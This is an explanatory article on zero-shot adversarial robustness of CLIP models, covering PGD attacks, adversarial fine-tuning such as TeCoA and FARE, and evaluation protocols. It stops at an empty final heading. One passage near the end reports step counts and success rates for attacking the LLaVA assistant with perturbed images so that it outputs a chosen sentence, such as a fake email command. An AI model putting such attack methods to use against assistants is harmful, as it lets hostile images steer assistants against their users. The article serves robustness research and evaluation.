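# Zero-shot robustness in large pretrained models: what it means and how it is measured

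## Zero-shot classifiers and adversarial examples

Zero-shot robustness is a pretrained model's ability to answer correctly on a task it had no training examples for, even after someone has altered the input to make it fail. The idea combines two lines of research that developed separately. One led to models such as CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, which can sort pictures into categories the user names in English. The other began with the discovery that changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify it.

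### How CLIP classifies without task training

An ordinary image classifier is trained on labelled photographs to give one score for each category in a fixed list, so adding a category requires new labelled photographs and more training. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, avoided this requirement by training two networks together on 400 million image-text pairs collected from the internet. The image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and the text encoder turns text into an embedding of the same length.

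The two encoders learn from batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. Combining every image in a batch with every text gives about a billion possible pairings, of which only 32,768 are real. For each pairing, CLIP computes the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the real pairs and lower that of the others. For a single image, this amounts to picking the correct text from the 32,768 in the batch.

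Classification is the same operation with a shorter list of options. The user writes one text per class, usually "a photo of a" followed by the class name. The text encoder embeds each of these, the image encoder embeds the picture, and the predicted class is the one whose text has the highest cosine similarity with the picture. Write φ for the image encoder, ψ for the text encoder and t₁ to t_K for the texts of the K classes. The prediction for an image x is then

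$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_{k=1,\dots,K} \cos\big(\phi(x), \psi(t_k)\big), \qquad \cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|_2 \, \|v\|_2}$$

Suppose the picture shows a dog and the user has named three classes. With made-up similarities, the result might look like this:

| Text | Cosine similarity | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a photo of a dog | 0.27 | 95.2% |
| a photo of a cat | 0.24 | 4.7% |
| a photo of a horse | 0.18 | 0.01% |

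The dog text has the highest similarity, so the prediction is "dog". The last column comes from a softmax. CLIP multiplies each similarity by a scale factor, takes the exponential, and divides by the sum of the exponentials over all classes. The model learns the scale factor during training, up to a cap of 100, and the table uses 100. Scaling doesn't change the ranking, but it can turn a similarity gap of only 0.03 into 95% confidence.

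The wording of the texts somewhat affects accuracy. A bare class name can be ambiguous (ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs in a thousand classes, uses "crane" for both the bird and the machine), and single words were rare among the texts CLIP trained on. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet from the "a photo of a" template, and another 3.5 from averaging the embeddings of 80 differently worded texts per class. Their best CLIP model matched the 76.2% accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a conventional classifier, but used none of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

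### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to each that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. They found one for every picture they tried. In one set, the network labelled every altered photograph "ostrich", though a person would still have easily recognised what each one showed. They called such inputs adversarial examples. Many of them also fooled other networks, including some trained on different images, so the errors were not specific to one training run.

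Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial distortion does. When the same researchers added so much random noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, a network still classified 51% correctly. It classified none of the adversarial versions correctly, even though their distortion was many times smaller.

To compare models, researchers need to fix how much an attacker may change an image. Digital images usually store each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. The most common limit in work on CLIP uses the ℓ∞ norm (read "ell-infinity"), which is the size of the largest change to any of these numbers. If an attacker raises one value by 2, lowers another by 1 and leaves the rest alone, the ℓ∞ norm of the change is 2. The largest permitted norm is called the perturbation radius, ε. Papers write it as a fraction of 255 because software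 typically rescales colour values to between 0 and 1.

Take a pixel whose red value is 120. At ε = 1/255 the attacker may set it anywhere from 119 to 121, at 2/255 from 118 to 122, and at 4/255 from 116 to 124. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker may move every colour value of every pixel at once. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, describe changes at 2/255 as completely imperceptible and say that a user who pays close attention could notice those at 4/255. For a zero-shot classifier the definition is then short. An image z is an adversarial example for an image x with correct class y if

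$$\hat{y}(z) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|z - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that such small changes can matter because an image has so many pixels. Suppose a model computes a score as a weighted sum of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 by 224 pixel image, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker changes each value by 2/255, raising it where the weight is positive and lowering it where the weight is negative. Each change adds less than 0.0001 to the score, but together they add about 11.8. If the attacker chose the directions at random, most of the changes would cancel out and the score would typically shift by about 0.03.

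Deep networks are not weighted sums, of course. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like weighted sums for the same effect to appear, and their evidence was that an attack built on this assumption works. It computes the gradient of the network's error with respect to the input, which gives for each colour value the direction that makes the error grow, and moves every value by ε in that direction, once. One of their networks for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images. (The radius there was 0.25, far larger than anything in the CLIP literature, but the digits are essentially black and white and stay readable.)

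### Projected gradient descent, step by step

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats that single move in smaller steps. In the usual setting, the attacker knows the weights of both encoders and the class texts, but changes only the picture. Against the dog classifier above, the attack runs as follows.

1. Start from the original picture, or from a random point within the radius around it.
2. Embed the current picture, compute its similarity to the three texts and convert these to probabilities. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. At 95.2% for "dog" it is about 0.05.
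3. Work backwards through the image encoder to find, for each colour value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
4. Move every colour value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
5. If a value has now moved more than ε from the original, put it back at the limit. Do the same for any value that has left the valid range of colours. This is the "projection" in the name.
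6. Return to step 2, for 10 rounds, or 100, or more.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and L for the loss, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big)$$

With ε at 2 and α at 1 on the 0 to 255 scale, the first two rounds might raise the red value from 120 to 122. A third step upward would make it 123, and the projection would return it to 122. If the gradient later changes sign, the value can fall again. The pixel changes together shift the embedding of the whole picture. After the last round, the similarities might be 0.22 for "dog", 0.26 for "cat" and 0.19 for "horse". The probability of "dog" is then 1.8%, the loss is about 4, and the prediction is "cat". Each similarity changes only modestly, but the attack works because the original gap was small.

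PGD is trusted in large part because of experiments in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). The loss has many local peaks, and a run that climbs a low one would make a model look safer than it is. To see whether this was a problem, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at different places but at very similar loss values, with no outliers. From this, the researchers conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. This remains a conjecture, and the experiments used small images and networks with fixed categories. A failed PGD run does not prove that no adversarial example exists, which is one reason evaluators often turn to AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks.

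### Training against the attack

The obvious remedy is to train on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues did so with a half-and-half mixture of ordinary images and images from their one-step attack, and the error rate of their digit classifier on such attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues gave the idea the form that it has kept since, a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

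$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here θ is the network's weights, δ is the change to the image, and 𝔼 is the average over training images x with their labels y. The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the permitted change that makes the loss as large as possible while the weights are fixed. The outer minimization is the training, which adjusts the weights to make the average of these worst-case losses as small as possible. In practice, for each batch of images, the training program runs PGD against the current network and then updates the weights on the altered images. It runs PGD again for the next batch because the old adversarial examples may no longer fool the updated network.

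If the inner maximization were solved exactly, a near-zero loss would guarantee that no permitted change fools the network on those images. PGD only approximates the maximum, so the guarantee is approximate too. Training also did not bring the loss near zero on harder data. The best model that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attacks, compared with more than 89% for their best model on handwritten digits. They also found that a network needs much more capacity to resist attacks than to classify unaltered images.

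The method also takes a lot of compute, because ten steps of PGD add ten forward and backward passes to every weight update. Researchers have therefore tended to start from the finished CLIP model and train it adversarially for a short time, which is called adversarial fine-tuning. Schlarmann and colleagues did this for two epochs on ImageNet and estimated that it took about 0.2% of the compute used for CLIP's original training. TeCoA and FARE, the two best-known recipes for CLIP, share the min-max form but use different losses.

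### The collapse of undefended CLIP

Szegedy and colleagues presented adversarial examples in 2014, Mądry and colleagues published the min-max form of adversarial training in 2018, and CLIP followed in 2021. In December 2022, Mao and colleagues asked in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* whether adversarial training on a small dataset can make a model like CLIP robust on tasks outside that dataset. Earlier work gave little basis for predicting the answer, because Mądry and colleagues had trained and tested each network on the same categories, whereas a CLIP user creates a new classifier with each new list of texts.

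Undefended CLIP loses nearly all its zero-shot accuracy under very small adversarial changes. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) ran ten steps of PGD against a CLIP model that classified 59.7% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly. Accuracy fell to 1.2% at 1/255, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store. Random noise of up to 4/255 on the same pictures left accuracy at 59.3%, so the model tolerates small changes that aren't chosen to fool it. Across 16 datasets, average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 2.7% at 1/255. The remaining accuracy was mostly on datasets of easily distinguished everyday objects, such as Caltech101 (14.7%) and STL10 (11.0%), while accuracy on aircraft models was zero.

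A larger model and a higher starting accuracy did not protect against attack. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked ViT-L/14, the CLIP image encoder used in several assistants that answer questions about pictures, with two automatically tuned versions of PGD, each run for 100 steps. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.9% on unaltered pictures to 0.0% at 2/255.

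## What counts as zero-shot robustness

Undefended CLIP's score of 0.0% under attack needs little interpretation, but scores are harder to interpret once someone has trained the model to resist attacks. A robust accuracy of 40%, for example, may have been measured on images and classes much like those in that training or on quite different ones, and papers use "zero-shot robustness" for both. Some papers also use the term for results that involve no attacker.

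### The definition

Take a test dataset D, a list of class texts T and a perturbation radius ε. A test picture passes only if the model gives the correct class for every picture that the attacker could turn it into. Robust accuracy is the probability that a picture drawn from D passes:

$$R_\varepsilon(D,T) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\, \hat{y}_T(z) = y \ \text{ for every valid image } z \text{ with } \|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \,\big]$$

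Here y is the correct class of x, and ŷ_T(z) is the prediction for z when the user supplies the texts in T. Zero-shot adversarial robustness is this probability on an unseen dataset, one not used to make the model robust. At ε = 0 the formula gives clean accuracy.

The unaltered picture is one of the permitted pictures, so a picture that the model misclassifies before any attack counts as a failure. Robust accuracy therefore can't exceed clean accuracy or rise as ε grows. Published scores don't always fit this pattern. Yucel, Cinbis and Duygulu (2020), in *A Deep Dive into Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning*, attacked every test picture, including those their model already misclassified, and then counted correct answers. On AWA2, a set of animal photographs, accuracy rose from 14.8% to 16.4% when they made a one-step attack ten times larger, mainly because the attack changed some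 wrong answers to the right class.

The word "every" also makes the quantity impossible to compute exactly for a large network. Suppose a model classifies 60 of 100 pictures correctly and PGD finds adversarial examples for 35 of those 60. The measured robust accuracy is 25%, but the true value is 25% or less, since a better attack might succeed on more pictures. The formula assumes an attacker with full knowledge and unlimited computing power, so an attack that uses less knowledge can err only by overestimating robust accuracy.

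Robust accuracy depends on the list of texts as well as the pictures. In the made-up example of the dog, the attack moved the similarities to 0.22 for "dog", 0.26 for "cat" and 0.19 for "horse". If the user had offered only "dog" and "horse", the model would still have called the altered picture a dog. Adding a class to the list can lower robust accuracy on the pictures already in the test but cannot raise it, because the attacker has one more wrong answer to aim for. A score on ten classes is therefore not comparable with a score on 397, even at the same radius.

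If researchers keep whichever training run scores best on the test datasets, they have used those datasets to make the model robust, even though it never trained on their images. Xing and colleagues held out a tenth of the source dataset's training images for evaluation to avoid consulting the downstream datasets, which they describe as a departure from the original implementations of the methods they compared.

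*TIMA* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues) defines the goal more broadly, requiring a method to transfer robustness to new tasks and also preserve the model's accuracy on classes it has not seen before. Robust accuracy alone doesn't separate these two aims. A robust accuracy of 30% could come from a model that recognises only slightly more than 30% of unaltered pictures, or from one that recognises 80% of them but misclassifies most of those under attack. Distinguishing the two cases requires the clean accuracy on the same dataset.

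### Uses of the phrase

Radford and colleagues described zero-shot CLIP as "much more robust" than ImageNet-trained models of equal accuracy. They meant robustness to natural changes in the data, such as drawings in place of photographs. Researchers often measure this as effective robustness, the accuracy on changed data beyond what a model's accuracy on the original data predicts. Their claim does not conflict with CLIP's collapse under PGD, because natural changes, unlike PGD's, are not chosen by following the model's gradient.

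Other statements about CLIP's zero-shot robustness refer to the robust accuracy of the model as OpenAI released it. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports an average of 2.69% across 15 datasets under AutoAttack. Every dataset counts as unseen here only because the model had no robust training. The figure is a baseline and can't be evidence that robustness transfers, since the model had none to begin with.

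Most later work on CLIP uses "zero-shot robustness" as *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022) did, to mean robust accuracy on other datasets after the model has been made robust on one. According to the survey *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), this is difficult because the model has to learn robustness that generalises, not just memorise the attack patterns of one dataset. The 2022 paper's main result is an average gain of more than 31 percentage points "over ImageNet and 15 zero-shot datasets". Since ImageNet was the source dataset, that average mixes ordinary robust accuracy with zero-shot robust accuracy.

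Averaging in-distribution and zero-shot scores together can change which method looks better. In the AutoAttack results of *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, TeCoA averages 37.6% over all 15 datasets and FARE 37.2%. Without ImageNet, the usual source dataset, TeCoA averages 37.5% and FARE 37.8%. These gaps are too small to show which method is better, but the reversal fits a wider pattern. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports "in-distribution" and "zero-shot" scores separately, and finds that TeCoA does best on ImageNet while FARE does better elsewhere.

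Some researchers reject this usage. Tong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, argue that adversarial training on a particular dataset can overfit the model to it and "is not a true zero-shot scenario". They call their own method "truly zero-shot" because it involves no training and works on each picture at inference. Results from Xing and colleagues support the overfitting claim. They fine-tuned CLIP with TeCoA on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The model's clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 70.9% on TinyImageNet, but its average on 16 other datasets fell from 61.5% to 40.3%.

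Even if the model overfits during fine-tuning, its scores on 15 of the 16 datasets still measure zero-shot transfer, however poor, because the fine-tuning did not use those datasets. The exception is ImageNet, the parent of TinyImageNet. The model has, however, been trained on examples of attacks, so "truly zero-shot" sets a stricter condition on the defence without changing the test datasets. It also drops the 2022 question of how robustness transfers, because there is no source dataset for it to transfer from. Both usages are current. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) discusses adversarial fine-tuning under "zero-shot adversarial robustness" and training-free methods under "zero-shot robustness".

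An older meaning comes from zero-shot learning, a field that predates CLIP. Its models train on some classes and then have to recognise others from a description alone. Yucel and colleagues tested a model of this type on CUB, a collection of 200 bird species described by 312 attributes. The model learns a matrix W that scores how well the visual features θ(x) of a picture fit the attribute list φ(y) of a class:

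$$F(x,y;W) = \theta(x)\, W^{\top} \phi(y)$$

The model can score pictures against a species' attribute list even if it was not trained on any photographs of that species. This is similar to what CLIP does, except that CLIP uses English text instead of attribute lists. A one-step attack cut the model's accuracy on the unseen species from 54.5% to 18.5%.

Work in this tradition uses a standard test, which allows only the unseen classes as answers, and a generalized test, which also allows the training classes, which models tend to predict instead. Before any attack, Yucel and colleagues' model correctly classified 62.0% of AWA2's unseen-class pictures in the standard test and 15.3% in the generalized test. The attribute-based approach has become less prominent since CLIP, but researchers still study its robustness, for instance in *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning* (2025).

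Work on CLIP has kept this vocabulary but uses it somewhat loosely. In *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained image models on ImageNet and tested them on ten other datasets. They call this the generalized setting because the datasets contain both familiar and novel categories. But on each dataset, the model chose only among that dataset's classes, without ImageNet's thousand classes as additional options. The older generalized test was so hard because models had to choose among training classes and new classes together.

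### What can be unseen

Much of this disagreement is about what is new to the model, which can be the images, the classes, the kind of task or the kind of attack. A model can do well on one of these and fail on another. The scores can differ widely, as they do for the TeCoA model that Xing and colleagues fine-tuned on TinyImageNet with attacks at 1/255.

| Test data | Radius of the test attack | What is new | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
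|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | images | 70.9% | 48.6% |
| STL10 | 1/255 | image collection, some classes | 87.4% | 70.1% |
| FGVCAircraft | 1/255 | image collection, aircraft classes | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| Average of 16 other datasets | 1/255 | mixed | 40.3% | 26.5% |
| Average of the same 16 | 4/255 | mixed, and the radius | 40.3% | 6.5% |

A test of zero-shot robustness must at least use images the model has not seen in training. But an ordinary test on held-out images from the source dataset also does this, and almost nobody would call it zero-shot. Images from a different dataset make a harder test because the cameras, backgrounds and image sizes also change.

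A test can use new classes without using a new dataset. Li and colleagues used CIFAR-FS, an existing benchmark that splits the hundred classes of CIFAR100, a set of small photographs, into 64 for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing. They adversarially trained a small image network to match its embeddings to CLIP's text embeddings of the class names. Related words have nearby embeddings, so a network that has learned to recognise attacked pictures of tables and lions may also recognise attacked pictures of chairs and tigers. Choosing among five test classes at a time, the network correctly classified 55.6% of unaltered pictures and 36.5% of pictures under AutoAttack at 8/255, where guessing would give 20%. The image network had not been trained on photographs of these classes, so some robustness carried over to new classes, although the pictures came from the same dataset as the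 training pictures and the text encoder had already learned the class names.

Robustness carries over less well when the new classes are of a different kind from the training classes. One of Li and colleagues' larger models, which they trained on ImageNet, kept 41.1% robust accuracy at 8/255 on STL10, but only 4.6% on a dataset of textures and 4.3% on a dataset of scenes. They suggest that one reason is how much these datasets differ from ImageNet. Another is surely the number of possible answers, since STL10 has ten classes and the scene dataset has 397.

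A low robust accuracy on new classes does not necessarily mean that robustness failed to transfer, because the model may misclassify most of the images even before an attack. The TeCoA model in the table correctly classifies only 5.3% of unaltered aircraft pictures, so its robust accuracy on them cannot exceed 5.3%. Undefended CLIP correctly classifies 20.1% of the same pictures.

For a new kind of task, the formula needs a small change. A caption isn't simply right or wrong, and there is no fixed list of answers. One can replace the pass-or-fail test by a score s that compares the model's output f(z) with a reference answer y, and take the worst score the attacker can force:

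$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D} \; \min_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} s\big(f(z), y\big)$$

If s is 1 for a correct class and 0 otherwise, this is robust accuracy again. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* treats captioning and question answering as zero-shot because the models were not explicitly trained on the images and prompts involved. The label fits less well when the assistant itself is also trained against attacks. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) add adversarial examples when training their assistant to follow instructions about pictures. The assistant has therefore already been trained to answer questions about attacked pictures, though the test pictures may be new.

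An attack can count as new just because its radius is larger than the one used in training. Ma and colleagues fine-tune at 1/255 and describe attacks at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 as "unseen". In the table, average robust accuracy falls from 26.5% at 1/255 to 6.5% at 4/255. But when Xing and colleagues fine-tuned with TeCoA at 4/255 instead, the model still reached only 10.0% under attacks of that size. Most of the drop therefore comes from the larger radius being harder, and fairly little from its being new. A test of an unseen attack needs this comparison with a model trained on that attack to separate the effect of novelty from that of difficulty.

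### Hard cases

CIFAR10 and STL10 appear in nearly every list of zero-shot datasets, but their classes are broad categories such as dogs, cats, birds and trucks, and ImageNet includes many kinds of each. Under AutoAttack, the TeCoA model in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* reaches 82.1% on STL10 and 58.2% on CIFAR10, compared with 39.1% on ImageNet itself. It scores higher on the zero-shot datasets, which are supposed to be the harder test, probably mainly because their labels are broader. An attack that makes the model confuse two breeds of terrier causes an error on ImageNet but not on STL10, where both breeds are labelled as dogs.

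These scores measure transfer to a new collection of images with broader labels, but they are weak evidence about transfer to new classes. A stricter definition would count only images whose class has no counterpart in the source dataset. Li and colleagues note that all ten of their test datasets contain some categories missing from ImageNet, such as statues in one and dolphins in another, but their scores average over the familiar categories too. The stricter definition would also need a rule for what counts as a counterpart, since ImageNet has no class for deer but does have gazelles and impalas.

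The overlap is sometimes more direct. Xing and colleagues fine-tune on TinyImageNet and count ImageNet among the downstream datasets, although TinyImageNet takes its classes and pictures from ImageNet. Most of ImageNet's classes don't appear in TinyImageNet, so the score still partly measures transfer. Ma and colleagues also fine-tune on TinyImageNet but list TinyImageNet itself under the heading "Zero-shot datasets". That score doesn't measure transfer to an unseen dataset under even the loosest definition, so an average that includes it overstates how much of the evidence is zero-shot.

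ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch pose the opposite problem to the split of CIFAR100. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches of all 1,000. Some papers count both as zero-shot datasets, but for a model made robust on ImageNet photographs, every class is familiar and only the style of the pictures is new. Robust accuracy on these datasets is still useful because it measures whether robustness survives a change of style. It combines the natural changes that Radford and colleagues had in mind with an attacker. A definition that requires new classes would exclude both datasets, while one that requires only a new collection would admit them. Neither definition is wrong, but averaging results from these datasets with results from datasets that have new classes mixes two kinds of robustness, which makes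 the average harder to interpret.

Some test pictures may well have been among CLIP's training pairs, because OpenAI collected the pairs from the internet, where public test datasets are also found. Hardly any everyday class would count as unseen in the older sense of zero-shot either, because Radford and colleagues built the collection by searching for 500,000 terms, starting with every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia.

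This overlap between pretraining data and test pictures is less of a problem than one might expect for a model that became robust only in later fine-tuning. Undefended CLIP had exactly the same pretraining, and its average robust accuracy is still below 3%, so seeing a picture in ordinary training evidently doesn't protect a model from attacks on that picture. The overlap could still inflate the score indirectly, because a model that has memorized a picture is more likely to classify the unaltered version correctly, and robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. A stricter definition would exclude test pictures with near-copies in the pretraining data, but applying it requires access to that data.

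The argument fails when the pretraining itself is adversarial. Wang, Xie and colleagues train ΔCLIP from scratch on web-scale data, with adversarial attacks throughout training. They report that its robustness on ImageNet beats that of the previous best models by about 20%. This looks like an unusually strong zero-shot result, because ImageNet was the source dataset for earlier models such as TeCoA but not for ΔCLIP. However, any test picture in the web data would have served as an adversarial training example, with a caption in place of a label. Someone would have to search the web data to check that the test pictures were "not used to make the model robust".

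The last case needs no data overlap. If a classifier answers "tumour" to every picture, no attack can change its answer, so its robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy at every radius. On a dataset where half the pictures show tumours, it scores 50%. The formula counts this score as zero-shot robustness, although nothing has transferred and the answer doesn't depend on the picture. The scores of one TeCoA model on PCAM, a two-class dataset of tissue images, are close to those of such a classifier. With a thousand equally common classes, a constant answer would score only 0.1%, so the problem is serious mainly for datasets with few classes.

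One remedy is to credit a model only for what it achieves beyond the best constant answer. If p is the share of the most common class, the corrected score is

$$\frac{R_\varepsilon - p}{1 - p}$$

which is 0 for the constant classifier and 1 for a perfect one. Another is to report robust accuracy separately for each class. The classifier that always answers "tumour" would then score 100% on tumours and 0% on healthy tissue.

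## How zero-shot robustness is measured

Researchers usually measure zero-shot robustness by fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet or TinyImageNet to make it robust, then attacking the fine-tuned model on 13 to 16 other datasets and averaging the scores. The average depends on the attack, its radius, the list of datasets and the images sampled from each. Papers differ on all of these, so averages from different papers are rarely directly comparable.

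### The test datasets

Schlarmann and colleagues used a typical list. The table gives their percentage scores for two versions of CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder, both fine-tuned on ImageNet at a radius of 4/255. Only TeCoA4's fine-tuning used ImageNet's labels; FARE4's used none. The "attacked" columns show robust accuracy at 4/255.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | TeCoA4 clean | TeCoA4 attacked | FARE4 clean | FARE4 attacked |
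|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | everyday objects | 101 | 78.4 | 60.9 | 84.7 | 64.1 |
| StanfordCars | car models | 196 | 37.9 | 8.4 | 63.8 | 12.7 |
| CIFAR10 | animals and vehicles | 10 | 79.6 | 37.1 | 77.7 | 34.6 |
| CIFAR100 | mixed small photographs | 100 | 50.3 | 21.5 | 56.5 | 20.2 |
| DTD | textures | 47 | 38.0 | 16.4 | 43.8 | 17.3 |
| EuroSAT | satellite images | 10 | 22.5 | 6.6 | 18.3 | 11.1 |
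| FGVCAircraft | aircraft models | 100 | 11.8 | 2.1 | 22.0 | 2.6 |
| Flowers | flower species | 102 | 38.4 | 12.4 | 58.1 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet-R | paintings, cartoons, sculptures | 200 | 74.3 | 41.9 | 80.2 | 40.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | sketches | 1,000 | 54.2 | 34.2 | 56.7 | 30.9 |
| PCAM | tissue images | 2 | 50.0 | 44.0 | 50.0 | 50.2 |
| OxfordPets | cat and dog breeds | 37 | 76.1 | 55.2 | 87.1 | 50.7 |
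| STL10 | animals and vehicles | 10 | 93.4 | 74.3 | 96.0 | 74.4 |
| **Average** | | | 54.2 | 31.9 | 61.1 | 32.4 |

Other lists add datasets of scenes (SUN397) or dishes (Food101). The average weights every dataset equally, so PCAM, which has two classes, counts as much as ImageNet-Sketch, which has 1,000.

### Radii and protocols

The tests differ most visibly in the strength of their attacks. Wang and colleagues reused the attack of Schlarmann and colleagues, while *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a much weaker one for its main comparison across datasets.

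| Test | Datasets besides ImageNet | Radius | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and colleagues | 13 | 2/255 and 4/255 | two kinds of APGD, 100 steps each |
| Wang and colleagues | 14 | 4/255 | two kinds of APGD, 100 steps each |
| Liu and colleagues | 10 | 1/255 | PGD, 10 steps |

A model's score at one attack radius is a poor guide to its score at another. Schlarmann and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller encoder, ViT-B/32, with TeCoA at 1/255. It averages 38.2% on the 13 datasets under attacks of that size, but only 9.6% at 4/255, where the large TeCoA4 model averages 31.9%.

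Which method performs better can also depend on the radius. With the same small encoder, training radius and training budget, FARE and TeCoA compare as follows on the 13 datasets.

| Test radius | TeCoA average | FARE average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 53.1% | 60.5% |
| 1/255 | 38.2% | 38.0% |
| 2/255 | 26.6% | 20.1% |
| 4/255 | 9.6% | 2.9% |

The two methods appear equally robust at 1/255, which on its own would favor FARE for its clean accuracy, but TeCoA appears more than three times as robust at 4/255. Testing at several radii shows this difference and requires only more computing time.

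Even at the same radius, models trained with the same method can score very differently. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked two TeCoA models on ImageNet at 1/255. Both used a ViT-B/32 encoder and were fine-tuned on ImageNet at 1/255. The model released with the 2022 paper that introduced TeCoA had 35.8% accuracy under attack, and their own version, trained with more attack steps and fewer passes through the data, had 53.2%. In Liu and colleagues' table, TeCoA has 18.9% at the same radius, although the attack there was weaker and should have produced a higher score.

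The fine-tuning dataset may explain that last figure. Liu and colleagues state that they fine-tuned their baselines on ImageNet, yet their TeCoA model correctly classifies only 34.9% of unaltered ImageNet pictures, compared with 59.7% for undefended CLIP. Its scores on aircraft (5.31% clean, 2.49% attacked) match, to rounding, those Xing and colleagues reported for a model fine-tuned on TinyImageNet. If the numbers do come from a TinyImageNet model, the comparison puts TeCoA at a disadvantage unrelated to the attack.

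### What makes an attack strong

APGD, the main part of AutoAttack, is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with large steps and checks at intervals whether the loss is still rising. If progress has stalled, it halves the step size and continues from the best image found so far. Running PGD with a badly chosen step size is a common cause of misleadingly high scores, and APGD removes it by adjusting the step size automatically.

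AutoAttack runs APGD with two different losses because the usual one, cross-entropy (used in the PGD example with the dog), can fail. If CLIP's similarity for the correct class were 0.2 higher than for its nearest rival, the scale factor of 100 would bring the correct class's probability to within about two billionths of 1. Single-precision arithmetic rounds this to exactly 1, so the gradient vanishes and the attack stops making progress even if an adversarial example exists.

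The alternative is the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Write s_y for the score of the correct class, and s₍₁₎ and s₍₃₎ for the largest and third-largest scores of all classes. The loss is then

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{s_y - \max_{k \neq y} s_k}{s_{(1)} - s_{(3)}}$$

For the dog with similarities 0.27, 0.24 and 0.18, the loss is −0.03/0.09, or −0.33. After the attack, with 0.22 for "dog", 0.26 for "cat" and 0.19 for "horse", it is 0.04/0.07, or 0.57. The loss is positive when the model is wrong. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change the loss, because the factor cancels, so making a model more confident in this way doesn't hide its gradient from the attacker. The targeted version replaces the highest-scoring wrong class with one that the attacker picks in advance. Schlarmann and colleagues used it because the untargeted version, which the 2022 TeCoA paper had used, is weaker.

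The full AutoAttack adds two more attacks. One looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The other tries random square patches and uses only the model's outputs, which helps when the model's gradients are uninformative. Many papers on CLIP leave these two out to save time. A picture counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly after every attack. If two attacks each leave 40 of 100 pictures correctly classified, but only 30 are classified correctly after both, robust accuracy is 30%.

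The number of steps matters most at small radii. Undefended CLIP has 14.7% accuracy on Caltech101 when Liu and colleagues attack it with ten steps of PGD at 1/255. Schlarmann and colleagues ran their two 100-step attacks at the same radius on a CLIP model of similar clean accuracy, and its accuracy under attack averaged 0.3% over 13 datasets including Caltech101. Even if the model scored zero on the other 12 datasets, its accuracy on Caltech101 would be below 5%.

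Attacks that force a particular output need far more steps. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA, an assistant that joins a language model to CLIP's image encoder, to make it print an exact sentence they had chosen. At 2/255, the attack succeeded on 59.3% of the pictures after 500 steps and on all of them after 10,000. For one target, a fake command to send an email, 500 steps worked on only 7 of 25 pictures. At 4/255, 500 steps were enough every time. An evaluator who stopped at 500 steps and 2/255 would have concluded that an undefended model resisted the attack on about 40% of the pictures.

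More computing time doesn't guarantee a stronger attack, however. Schlarmann and colleagues compared an older attack on image captioning with their own, which tries several reference captions in turn and stops attacking each image once its score has collapsed. They tested both on OpenFlamingo, another assistant, with a FARE4 encoder. At 4/255, its caption score (CIDEr, which rewards agreement with human-written captions) was 55.6 under the older attack and 21.7 under the new one. The older attack took over five hours on average, compared with 40 minutes for the new one.

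### An unfinished attack

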